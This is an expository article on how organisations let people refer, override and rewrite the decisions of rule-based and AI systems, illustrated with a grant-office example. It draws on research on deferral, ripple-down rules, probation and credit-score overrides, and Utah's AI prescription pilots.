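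Adding those questions to the first tree may not be worthwhile. Suppose the penalty for each extra leaf equals 10 errors, as in the earlier example with λ = 0.01. Deciding the applicants at leaf C without referring them removes referral penalties equal to 22.5 errors, so at most two extra leaves could be worthwhile, even if they matched the caseworkers' accuracy. The method can use a smaller penalty per leaf for later trees. It also gives the referred cases full weight in training and other cases less weight the further they are from the referred group, so a later tree can still learn from similar applicants.

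Heile and colleagues compared their trees with XGBoost, a program that combines hundreds of trees into one prediction. On all 25 datasets, the sequence of trees came within two percentage points of XGBoost's accuracy while referring no more than about 40% of cases. No earlier method managed this without referring most cases. On a dataset of Californian house prices, a single tree was right 88.9% of the time. The sequence reached 91.0%, the same as XGBoost alone, while referring at most a quarter of cases.

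They also found that the fallback can make far more errors on the cases it receives than the tree makes on those it keeps. They measured this with a single tree that could refer:

| Dataset | Tree's error on cases it kept | Fallback's error on referred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Phishing websites | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 31.6% | 36.2% |

Some gap is expected because the referred cases are harder, and the tree might have done even worse on them. Heile and colleagues also suspect a selection effect. A tree refers the kinds of cases on which the fallback did well in the training data, but for some of these the fallback had merely fitted noise, so its advantage shrinks or disappears on new cases.

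### Putting a person behind the tree

Both papers use an opaque model as the fallback, and neither tested a person in that role. On one income dataset, each referred case passed through about 5,500 yes-or-no checks in the original XGBoost model. An office that copied this design would give its least readable decisions to the applicants with the hardest cases.

Replacing the model with caseworkers requires measurements that the two papers did not need. A computer can run an opaque model on all 1,000 past applications in moments and count its errors at every leaf, while caseworkers would need more than 330 hours. As *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes, research on learning to defer usually models the human expert's performance explicitly. For the grant office, that means finding out:

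- how often caseworkers are wrong at each leaf, on past cases whose correct decisions are known, using the phone calls and interviews they would have in practice;
- how much time and delay each review costs, expressed in the same units as errors;
- whether the caseworkers stay as accurate when they handle a full day of referred cases, with the easy ones gone.

The office can measure caseworkers' accuracy on a sample of cases. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs only samples of the expert's decisions, and Madras and colleagues suggest drawing them from many decision-makers, since people tend to make similar mistakes. But small samples bring back the selection effect. Suppose caseworkers and the tree both get 30% of cases wrong at leaf C. In a sample of 20, caseworkers would still make two errors or fewer about 4% of the time, so their error rate would appear to be at most a third of the tree's.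 In a tree with 25 such leaves, this would probably happen at least once, and the office would refer that leaf's cases to caseworkers for no benefit. The office should therefore choose the leaves on one sample and check the choice on another.

Measurement gets harder once the system is running. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns from human answers that arrive late and only for the cases it refers. The grant office would see its caseworkers' decisions at leaves C and D but never at A and B. If the tree became less accurate at leaf A, perhaps because employers had changed how they report income, the referred cases would not show it. The office can check for this by sending caseworkers a random sample from every leaf. Checking 10% of the applicants at A and B would take 25 hours and find about five of the tree's 50 errors there, enough to notice a large change but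 not a small one.

### Rules that only advise

An office can also reverse the arrangement, so that a person decides every case and rules give advice on some of them. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, designed a program called TeamRules to do this. They made it advise selectively because experts need time to think through advice that contradicts their judgment, and often reject good advice or accept bad advice.

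The program first needs a record of the person's own decisions, how confident they were in each, and whether they gave way when advice contradicted them. From this it estimates *p*, the probability that the person will accept contradictory advice on a given case. The expected error is then

*p* × (error rate of the advice) + (1 − *p*) × (error rate of the person).

Suppose a rule is wrong about 10% of a group of applicants and a caseworker is wrong about 30%. If she accepts the rule's advice 80% of the time when it contradicts her own judgment, the expected error in those cases is 14%. If she accepts it 20% of the time, the error is 26%, and most of the effort spent on the advice is wasted. TeamRules chooses rules that lower this expected error, with a penalty for the contradictions the person has to resolve. It shows a recommendation only if a rule covers the case and *p*, the probability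 that the person will accept the advice, is at least 0.5.

This saves time, but Wolczynski and colleagues cite research showing that people who are confident in a decision are less likely to accept contrary advice, and that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The program would therefore tend to give no warning when a caseworker is confidently wrong, which is when a warning would be most valuable. The researchers tested TeamRules on three real and two artificial datasets with simulated people, and it balanced accuracy and effort better than other rule-based methods. Real caseworkers, however, might change their habits once they notice that advice appears only in certain cases.

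### Allowing overrides only where a rule is weak

Another way to limit human effort, and human error, is to permit overrides only for some rules. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, tested this with an AI program as the reviewer, at a supercomputing centre where a chatbot answers users' questions. A list of 28 rules diagnoses why an answer was poor, for example because the documentation lacked the information or because the search failed to find it. The AI reviewer then searches the documentation and may disagree with the diagnosis. It can replace the diagnosis only if one of seven kinds of rule decided the case, all based on evidence that the reviewer can check. Otherwise the system records the disagreement for a person to review.

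The reviewer was most useful when the rule list had drawn its conclusion from missing or weak evidence, because a further search could fill the gap. On 150 cases that experts had diagnosed, the gate corrected nine diagnoses and spoiled none. An earlier comparison measured how often several policies agreed with the experts:

| Who makes the diagnosis | 99 cases used for tuning | 45 other cases |
|---|---|---|
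| Rule list alone | 73% | 64% |
| AI reviewer in every case | 80% | 71% |
| AI reviewer if at least 80% confident | 77% | 67% |
| AI reviewer if a weak rule decided | 81% | 71% |

Letting the reviewer decide every case worked about as well as the gate, and on the 45 other cases the gate beat the rule list alone by only three. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the gate to be more accurate than an unrestricted reviewer. They prefer it because people can inspect its conditions and because it limits the damage if the reviewer gets worse. The reviewer's confidence worked poorly as a gate because the reviewer was often most confident when it already agreed with the rule list.

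A grant office could set up a similar gate for its officials. Some applicants reach leaf D only because their files contain no payslips, which the tree treats as having no steady job. An official who can phone the employer has a good reason to override the tree there. At leaf A, the income figure looks like solid evidence, so a gate based only on the leaf would block an override even if the applicant proved that most of her income was a one-off insurance payment. The gate would work better if it also allowed an override when an official attached new evidence.

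### Errors that referral does not reach

After the office refers leaves C and D, 85 errors remain. The caseworkers make 35 of them. The tree makes the other 50 at leaves A and B, where no person sees the cases before the decisions go out. Reducing the referral charge to zero would not lower this total, because the caseworkers would also make 25 errors at each of these leaves, correcting some of the tree's mistakes and introducing as many of their own.

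The caseworkers may still be able to correct some cases, such as the eight applicants whose insurance payments put them above the income ceiling. The tree cannot refer only these eight because it cannot separate them from the other 492 applicants at leaf A. But the eight know about their payments, and some will call to complain. If all eight call and an official overrides the refusals, errors fall from 85 to 77 after eight reviews. Referring all of leaf A would take 500 reviews and, on the office's figures, leave the number of errors unchanged.

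Officials need this kind of outside information before they override decisions at leaves A and B, where only one in fifteen is wrong. Referral could also encourage the mistaken belief that the tree flags every doubtful case. An office that uses referral leaves therefore still needs a way for applicants and officials to reopen cases the tree did not refer.

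## Turning an override into a new rule

An official who overrides a refusal decides only that case, so the tree will still refuse similar applicants next year. Changing the rule affects every later case of the same kind, usually without anyone reviewing them.

### When the same override keeps coming back

Repeated overrides suggest a missing condition if the cases share a fact that their path does not test. Suppose the grant office runs its tree without referrals, and officials override 11 of the 100 grants at leaf D in a year. They override seven of the 12 grants to applicants with savings above 50,000, but only four of the other 88. Officials evidently distinguish applicants with high savings from the rest, but the tree cannot, because all 100 took the same path.

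The overrides may have other explanations. If officials keep correcting the same answer and not the outcome, the problem may be in the data rather than the tree. The office can then use the corrections to improve how it collects answers, much as SemTree reuses corrections as training data. If one official made all seven overrides, they may reflect that official's personal opinion about people with savings.

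A new rule would also apply to the five savers whose grants nobody overrode, so the office would treat all twelve alike, and officials would no longer have to find such cases by reading files. But a mistaken rule would apply just as widely. If 60% of overrides are right, as in the earlier example, and the office turns each one into a rule, 40% of its new rules will be based on mistaken overrides.

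Some corrections should therefore remain one-offs. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts the corrections people give to AI coding assistants. An instruction that concerns only the current task does not become a lasting rule, and a correction with unclear scope stays inactive. For other corrections, the software records when the rule applies and what its exceptions are. In tests with simulated users, assistants with this software violated users' preferences less often than assistants with any other memory system tested, though the rate still ranged from 13% to 69%. A grant office's software would follow a new rule every time, so sorting corrections matters even more there.

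### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen developed a method for adding such rules in the late 1980s, after Garvan ES1, a program that added clinical comments to laboratory reports, proved difficult to maintain. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) summarises the idea behind the method, which is that experts justify a conclusion in a particular context rather than explain how they reached it. For example, an official may struggle to state a general policy on savings, but she can probably say at once why one applicant should not get a grant when another did.

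The method, known as ripple-down rules, asks only for that kind of answer:

1. The system gives a conclusion. The expert rejects it and enters the right one.
2. The system retrieves the case stored with the rule that misfired. This "cornerstone case" is the one that led an expert to write the rule. Early versions also listed how the two cases differed.
3. The expert picks at least one condition that is true of the new case and false of the cornerstone case.
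4. The system attaches the new rule as an exception beneath the rule that misfired, and stores the new case as its cornerstone.

A case reaches the exception only if it satisfies the rule above, and the last rule it satisfies determines the outcome. In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule.

Suppose a man with a low income, no children and no steady job reaches leaf D, and the tree grants his application. The official sees that he lives on savings of 80,000 and refuses the application. The case stored with leaf D is a laid-off cleaner aged 34 with 400 in the bank. The man is 58, so he differs from her in both age and savings, and the official has to choose which difference to use in the new rule. The table shows how different choices would affect the 100 applicants at leaf D, 40 of whom the tree wrongly pays.

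| Condition for refusing | Applicants refused | Wrong grants corrected | Right grants spoiled | Errors at leaf D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no exception | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| older than 50 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 46 |
| savings above 50,000 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| savings above 50,000 that the applicant can withdraw | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

All three conditions leave the cleaner's grant unchanged, so they all pass the check, including the one that makes the tree worse. Preston, Compton and colleagues acknowledge in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that the check is "not total validation", because it protects only the stored cases.

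Storing more cases makes the check stricter. In the version that Preston and colleagues describe, one case can receive several conclusions, and a new rule must exclude every stored case that could reach it but should not get the new conclusion. The button that installs the rule stays inactive until the expert has dealt with all of these cases. Experts usually needed to see only two or three stored cases to write a precise enough rule. If the grant office stored all 60 correct grants at leaf D, the official who chose "savings above 50,000" would see two applicants whose money is locked in a pension. She could then add the condition about withdrawal. Before storing the grants, the office would need a panel to confirm which ones were correct.

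The exception cannot change any decision at leaves A, B or C. A low-income family with 80,000 in savings still reaches leaf B and gets a grant. If officials think savings should count there too, someone has to add a second exception.

### The pathology laboratory record

A large private pathology practice with laboratories in Australia and Asia has used ripple-down rules on a much bigger scale. Its software adds comments to test reports to help family doctors interpret them. One sample comment is that a patient's cholesterol is still high despite treatment, with a suggestion to consider a larger dose and repeat the test in four weeks. When a comment was wrong or missing, a pathologist could add a rule.

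*Ripple Down Rules*, a set of slides from the University of New South Wales, gives totals for seven of the practice's 20 rule sets. The software interpreted 6,302,456 cases, and the pathologists spent 353 hours over 29 months adding 16,558 rules. That is about 77 seconds per rule, one new rule for every 380 cases, and roughly 12 hours of work a month for all seven sets.

These figures are good evidence that experts can maintain a large set of rules during their ordinary work, without a programmer to write each rule. Richards reports that each rule took about a minute to add, even when rule sets contained thousands of rules. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which also used logs from the software's vendor, Pacific Knowledge Systems, found that experts kept adding rules for years, and just as quickly when rule sets were old and large. The paper assumes that they kept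 adding rules because changes were needed and the software made them easy.

The totals do not measure whether the comments improved treatment or patients' health. The slides give an error rate of 0.2%, but with a question mark after the word "error", and activity logs would miss mistakes that no pathologist noticed. Some of the people who published the laboratory's record worked for Pacific Knowledge Systems, which had a commercial interest in the result. That interest is less of a concern for a count of rules and hours than it would be for a claim about patients.

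A grant office should not expect to write sound rules in 77 seconds. The pathologists were reviewing reports anyway, so they saw the software's mistakes, but nobody in the grant office sees most of the decisions at leaves A and B. The comments also went to doctors, who could ignore them, while a grant refusal takes effect unless somebody intervenes.

### CoExplain: a person and a program edit the same tree

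Ripple-down rules leave the existing rules unchanged and add new ones beneath them. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a system that instead lets people rewrite the whole decision tree with a program's help. A neural network makes the predictions, and the user sees a tree that approximates it. In the study, the tree matched the network in about 97% of cases.

The user can change a threshold, add a question or rearrange the branches. CoExplain then converts the edited tree into a neural network with the same structure. Each question becomes a pair of units, one for yes and one for no. The next layer combines the answers along each path, and the last layer combines all paths that lead to the same decision. CoExplain can train this network on past cases, turn the result back into a tree, and show it beside the user's version. The user can accept some or all of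 the changes.

The program can make two kinds of change. A threshold change moves only the cut-offs, for example from savings of 50,000 to 42,000. A structural change can also add, remove or reorder questions. In both cases the user may want to limit how far the program goes, so training minimises a sum of three terms:

prediction error + λ₁ × difference from the user's decisions + λ₂ × difference from the user's tree.

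The last term counts the insertions, deletions and updates needed to turn one tree into the other. Two sliders in the interface set λ₁ and λ₂. A user can also lock a threshold, and the program then freezes the corresponding numbers in the network during training. It can freeze whole rules too, but Chen and colleagues warn that this may lower accuracy too much, and suggest a higher penalty for changing those rules instead. To be certain of keeping a rule, an office would have to check that it still appeared in the new tree.

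In the user study, 43 people from a university, aged 19 to 30, worked on three tasks: predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. To create a disagreement, Chen and colleagues trained the original model on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule derived from another. One group could only read the model's tree, one could edit rules by hand, and one used CoExplain. On each task, participants also guessed the model's answers in 20 cases.

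| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Guessed the model's answer, with the tree in view (range over tasks) | 62–77% | 88–93% | 88–94% |
| Model's accuracy on the original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

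Editing by hand lowered accuracy by 19 points on the original kind of data. Editing with CoExplain lowered it by about half as much and took half the time. On the guideline's kind of data, both editing groups had more accurate models than the readers, although the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. Whether the edits improved the policy therefore depends on which data resemble future cases, and a real office often does not know this when it changes a rule.

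The better guesses are also less impressive than they look, because people who edited the rules were predicting a model they had partly written, while the readers had to predict one that disagreed with their guideline. Similarly, participants could raise accuracy on the guideline's data just by copying the guideline. The study shows that people can move a model towards a rule they already have, but not that experienced officials would improve it.

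Participants who used CoExplain accepted about 90% of its suggested edits. One, whose age question the program kept removing, decided that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". Others objected when it dropped the number of bedrooms from the house-price rules. In an earlier study with 14 participants, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, but had trouble choosing thresholds. It might be sensible for officials to choose the questions and for the program to suggest the thresholds.

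Retraining can alter decisions anywhere in the tree, but an exception at leaf D affects only the applicants who reach it. Before accepting a retrained tree, an office should run it on last year's applications and read the files of applicants whose outcomes would change.

### Exceptions that pile up

Nobody can read 16,558 rules from start to finish, but the usual reply is that an official checking a decision needs to read only one path. Richards cites studies in which corrections were usually two or three rules deep, so the paths stayed fairly short. The same mistake may still need correcting in several places, as with savings at leaves B and D, but commercial versions can add the repeated exceptions automatically.

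This solves the official's problem better than the manager's. Someone who wants to know how the whole policy treats people with savings has to find every exception that mentions them. If the city changed the law on savings, the pure method would correct each old exception with another exception. Richards describes a later study in which deleting and pruning rules worked very well when circumstances changed. This suggests an office should clean up its rules from time to time.

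A clean-up can also remove useful exceptions. The rule about savings above 50,000 prevents only eight errors per 1,000 applications, so a program that rebuilt the tree with the earlier penalty per leaf would drop it. An office with a good reason to keep the rule would have to lock it or use a lower penalty.

### One person's mistake as policy

An official who wrongly overrides one grant harms one applicant, but if she chooses "older than 50" as the reason and the office makes it a rule, 18 applicants a year wrongly lose their grants. *A Simulation Framework for Knowledge Acquisition Evaluation* (Cao and Compton, 2005) analyses the kinds of errors human experts make when building rule sets, and uses that analysis to simulate how they build them, because experts are expensive to study.

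In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers questions about cancer trials and turns corrections into small reusable programs. Corrections to 299 questions produced 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the system's F1, a score that falls with both missing and wrong answers, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. Accuracy also rose from 84.1% to 90.5% on trials that had not appeared in any correction, so the system had learned more than the corrected answers. However, even a correct rule can cause errors when it is applied to the wrong cases.

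But on 17 questions about one class of drugs, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9%, because the system reused a rule it had learned for a related kind of question. The researchers had taken all the corrections from reference answers, so expert error did not cause the drop. Ripple-down rules make this failure less likely, because an exception beneath leaf D never applies to applicants at leaf C. An exception can still be too broad within its own leaf, as the age rule is.

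Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve every learned rule. Richards describes a version of ripple-down rules for call centres in which a rule can be pending, accepted or rejected, and several experts settle conflicts together. Another version counted how often each rule had fired and how often the pathologist had accepted its conclusion. The grant office could combine these ideas by leaving a new exception pending, listing the applicants it would have affected, and having a second official read some of their files. For the age rule, the list would contain 30 people, and the second official would probably soon notice that many of them had no savings.

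Approval makes the method slower, and some wrong decisions will go out while a good rule is pending, though officials can still override individual cases. Waiting for a second or third similar override would provide more evidence, but this could take years if the circumstance is rare.

### People who were never heard

An official refused a man with 80,000 in savings after looking at his circumstances. Turning that decision into a rule that refuses anyone with savings above 50,000 would also exclude eleven other people, without anyone checking their situations. Two of them have their money locked in a pension, which they could explain if asked.

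Overriding only individual cases also favours people who know how to ask for an override. Some of the eight applicants with insurance payments may not know that they can complain, and they will keep receiving refusals unless the office adds an exception at leaf A.

An exception that grants more applications may waste money, but nobody loses a grant because of it, whereas one that refuses more can hurt people who had no part in the case behind it. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the savings rule prevents ten units of harm and causes six. On these figures the rule is still worth having, but two more applicants with pension savings would make it harmful.

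The office could instead have the exception refer savers to a caseworker. At twenty minutes each, the twelve reviews would take four hours a year, and the two applicants with pensions could explain their situation before anyone decided. If caseworkers nearly always refused for the same reason, the office could then turn the referral into a refusal and include the condition about withdrawal.

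## Who may override, on what grounds, and how it is recorded

Officials have to override the rule in single cases while a new exception is pending, or when a circumstance is too rare to deserve one. An organisation must therefore decide who may do this, for what reasons, and what they must write down. Manuals and official guidance are good evidence of what staff may do, but not of what they do in practice. US federal probation officers, for instance, may raise or lower a person's risk level. But *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, found that only 2% of roughly 5,500 overrides from 2012 and 2013 lowered it.

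### How a probation officer overrides a risk level

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to score each person they supervise on probation or after prison. In the version that Cohen and colleagues studied, the score ranged from 0 to 18 points, based on 15 facts about matters such as criminal history, work and drug use. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. The risk level guides how closely the officer supervises the person.

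An officer who thinks a person's risk level is wrong can ask to change it. *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2018) describes two kinds of override. A policy override is available for four groups: sex offenders, persistently violent offenders, people with severe mental illness, and young offenders with long criminal records. An officer can request a discretionary override for any other reason, but must write a comprehensive justification. A supervising officer must approve both kinds. Officers can use the tool only after 16 hours of training and a test, which they retake every year.

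The policy on sex offenders recommends that officers start them at the highest level, assess how dangerous they are, and then lower the level for those who do not need it. In the 2012–13 data, officers had overridden the level of 77% of people convicted of sex offences. An override this common is close to a rule that officers apply by hand. Keeping it as an override at least means that an officer and a supervisor consider each case, and the other 23% kept their original level.

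### Keeping both decisions and the reason

If a grant official overrides a refusal by typing "grant" over "refuse", the office loses the tree's decision. It can no longer calculate its override rate or find out which of the tree's leaves officials distrust. The office should store the two decisions in separate fields, together with the path, the version of the tree, the date and the official's name. Early probation records had this problem. Cohen and colleagues started with 182,927 assessments but had to discard 90,585 of them, about half, because electronic data on overrides began only on 31 August 2012.

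The applicant's copy should also show that a person intervened. Oracle, which sells software for writing eligibility rules, demonstrates this with an invented case about whether an applicant's "centre of interest" is in Atlantis. An official who uses discretion must enter a reason, which the software saves with the case, and the decision report shows that the official applied discretion. The organisation can restrict this power to senior officials. The software checks only that the reason box isn't empty, so an official could presumably enter just "see file".

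Even thoughtful written reasons are hard to count. Probation officers often wrote long justifications, and Cohen and colleagues had to use text-mining software to sort them. The software classified 90% of the 3,121 overrides that officers had labelled discretionary. In 45% of the 3,121, the officer had given one of the policy reasons, such as severe mental illness. Officers had labelled 57% of all overrides discretionary, but the researchers' corrected figure was 31%. A manager who relied on the original labels would have greatly overestimated how often officers overrode the tool on their own judgement.

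A reason code, a category that the official picks from a list, makes this counting easy. The list should separate reasons that call for different responses. The grant office might use these:

- *Wrong fact on file.* This calls for an input correction, not an override.
- *Relevant fact missing from the tree.* If this keeps happening with the same fact, the office may need an exception.
- *Fact already in the tree, but given too little weight.* The office should check whether officials are counting it twice.
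- *Administrative reason.* The official wants a different procedure but does not think the tree is wrong.

Probation officers often override a risk tool because of factors it already scores, or for reasons that may have little to do with risk. They cited drug or alcohol problems in 35% of discretionary overrides, employment in 12% and criminal history in 11%, all of which the tool already scores. They cited location monitoring in 13% and financial penalties in 10%. Cohen and colleagues suspect that some of these overrides reflect the officer's workload more than the person's risk. Giving an officer more time for a demanding case may be sensible, but raising the risk level to get that time records the person as dangerous.

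Codes should come with a sentence or two of explanation. A second official who sees only "Relevant fact missing" will not know that an insurance payment went straight to the applicant's creditors, or where to find the bank statement.

### Limits, signatures and holds

An organisation can limit which decisions officials may override when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, overriding grants reduces harm only when more than three-quarters of those overrides are right, whereas overriding refusals reduces harm when more than a quarter are right. The organisation could reasonably let any official reverse a refusal but let only senior staff reverse a grant. In Oracle's example, officials can use discretion only when the rules have produced a negative answer.

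Limiting the size of overrides makes sense for policies that set levels or amounts. Probation officers can move a person from the lowest level directly to the highest. When they used a discretionary override on a low-risk person, they raised the person one level in 76% of cases and to the highest level in 11%. Requiring further evidence for moves of more than one level would have left most of these overrides unaffected and slowed the most drastic ones. Australia went much further in aged care and barred its assessors from overriding the algorithm.

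A second signature is meant to stop favouritism, careless overrides and honest mistakes. Suppose grant officials propose 100 overrides, 60 of them right, and a supervisor blocks half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. That leaves 54 right and 20 wrong, so accuracy across the 1,000 cases rises by 3.4 points, compared with 2 points without the supervisor. But officials need no signature to accept the tree's decision, so agreeing is always less work. If the paperwork halves the number of proposals and their quality stays the same, the gain falls to 1.7 points, less than without a supervisor. A signature also doesn't guarantee good overrides. Every probation override requires one, yet Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found no improvement in prediction.

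A hold, or gate, keeps a decision waiting for someone's approval, and is most useful when a mistake is hard to undo. In a Utah programme, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, and the state's medical board objected that it would do so without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that in the first phase a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the grant office, a hold on payments would protect money that is difficult to recover, but applicants would wait longer. A hold on refusals would delay only bad news, but applicants facing refusal may also need to know quickly so they can look for help elsewhere.

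### Credit scores and unequal treatment

Many lenders set a credit score cut-off and let loan officers override it. An approval below the cut-off is a low-side override, and a refusal above it is a high-side override. An officer might approve a woman just below the cut-off because she has savings that aren't counted in the score, or refuse a man above it because his employer says he has left his job.

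Lenders should count the two kinds separately, partly because they can learn much more from low-side overrides. A low-side override produces a loan, and the lender can compare its repayment with that of loans just above the cut-off. A high-side override, like a refused grant, leaves no outcome to check. The override rate also depends on which total the lender uses. If 10,000 people apply, 400 score below the cut-off and officers approve 100 of those, the rate is 1% of all applicants but a quarter of those the score would have refused. A lender that looks only at the 1% may think the cut-off has much more effect than it does.

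Lenders also use "reason code" to mean a reason they give a refused applicant, such as too much debt. US lenders have to give the real reasons for a refusal. After a high-side override, these are the officer's reasons, because the applicant's score was high enough to pass. A lender that recorded only the score would have no accurate reason to put in the refusal letter.

US bank supervisors examine overrides because overrides can bring back unequal treatment that a fixed cut-off would have prevented. Suppose 200 white and 200 black applicants have similar files and score just below the cut-off. Applying the cut-off would reject them all, but officers approve 24 of the white applicants and 8 of the black ones. The officers may have asked the white applicants about savings more often, without intending to favour anyone. US law prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of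 race. The federal banking agencies' 2009 fair-lending examination procedures listed relatively high rates of credit-score overrides as a warning sign of discrimination in underwriting.

An examiner who finds a gap in override rates between groups has to compare the files, because total rates can mislead. In the 2012–13 data, probation officers overrode the risk levels of 11.1% of white people and 6.4% of black people, but the rates for discretionary overrides alone were 3.1% and 2.8%. Nearly all of the gap came from policy overrides, most of them for sex offences. An office that recorded only the total could not have told whether individual judgement or written policy caused the gap.

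Individual officials' override rates will differ somewhat by chance. If the grant office's override rate is 10% and it assigns cases at random, an official with 200 cases will usually override between 12 and 28 of them. One who overrides 2 may be approving whatever the tree produces, and one who overrides 50 may be ignoring it. A manager should read some of their files before drawing either conclusion, since the rate doesn't show how many overrides were right. The office should not set a target rate, because officials could meet it by overriding cases at random.

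### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions to adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, and the system chooses a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can select only from topical treatments approved in advance. The company's clinicians handle any other medicine, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, so those cases are referrals. The short list limits the harm a wrong choice can do before a physician looks at it.

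In the pilot, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample.

Accounts of the details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician's approval in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's own post, in which two physicians independently approve each early prescription, later reviews happen at least weekly, and the final sample is 10% of prescriptions each month. The schedule matters to patients because someone with the wrong cream might use it for a day before a physician notices under daily reviews, or for a week under weekly ones.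 With a 10% sample, nine out of ten wrong prescriptions would not be routinely checked. A physician would still review every case with a side effect or an escalation, and patients can message a physician at any time.

To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. With one prescription for each of 100 patients, the agreement target allows five disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time, so the test should catch most systems that are clearly worse than the target. But a system with a true rate of 96%, which the company reports from earlier cases, would fail about a fifth of the time. Meeting the safety target is weaker evidence, because 100 patients could plausibly have no serious events even if the true rate were as high as about 3%.

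Agreement also depends on who reviews. The company's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, and a reviewer who sees the system's choice first may accept a treatment they would not have picked. The agreement target would be more informative if outside physicians chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's choice.

The state has other ways to intervene. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* says that the state audits such pilots and can end an agreement at any time. The department's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval from all parties for changes to the company's plan, and it bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The company also sends the state monthly reports, which KSL says cover matters such as the number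 of patients and their outcomes. To help improve the system, the reports should also include how often physicians changed a prescription, and why.

### The three arrangements compared

| | Federal probation | Credit scoring | Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can intervene | trained officer, with a supervisor's approval | loan officer, within the lender's rules | physician |
| Grounds | four policy groups, or a written justification | reasons the lender allows, such as savings the score ignores | clinical judgement |
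| Timing | after scoring, once the supervisor approves | normally before the applicant gets a decision | before the prescription for the first 100 patients, afterwards for later ones |
| Record | original and adjusted level, type of override, reason | score, decision and reason code, if the lender keeps all three | agreement with physicians, side effects, monthly reports to the state |

The timing partly reflects how easily someone can undo a mistake. A patient can stop using a cream, but a lender cannot simply take back a loan that an officer should not have approved. A probation officer can lower a risk level later, but the person will already have spent months under closer supervision.

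In probation, the supervisor checks the officer's departure from the tool, while the physicians in the Utah pilot check the system itself. They review every case in the first two stages, so they can find errors that nobody has reported. The Utah checks become lighter if the system performs well, but a probation officer whose overrides have been right for ten years still needs the same signature as a new officer. Probation departments could relax this requirement for officers with good records, but they would first have to measure each officer's override accuracy, which takes years when a typical officer overrides fewer than one case in ten.

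## Experiments on how people use the power to override

An office may need years to measure how accurate its officials' overrides are. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can count good and bad overrides within an hour. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as when people see a result or whether they may change it.

### Accepting a model that makes mistakes

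People often refuse to use a model once they know that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change its results. In a university laboratory, 288 participants forecast how 20 American school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's forecasts instead, but they knew that these were off by an average of 17.5 points on a 100-point scale.

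Only 32% of participants chose to use the model's forecasts when they could not change them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a second study, conducted online with 816 people, even slight control increased use of the model. When participants could not change its forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 points. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose a model for their next forecasts.

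*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a different task. The 280 participants had to predict how many bicycles would be rented in a given hour, based on the weather and the time. The share who chose to use the model was 51.1% when they could not change its predictions and 73.9% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles.

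In both experiments, participants who could adjust the model also made better predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to greater use of the model, since the people who could not change its forecasts were no worse at forecasting. The bicycle figures show the same pattern, with an average error of 128 bicycles in the group that could not change predictions, 110 in the group that could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 in a group that could change them freely. The model alone was wrong by about 80, so on average every group did worse than it.

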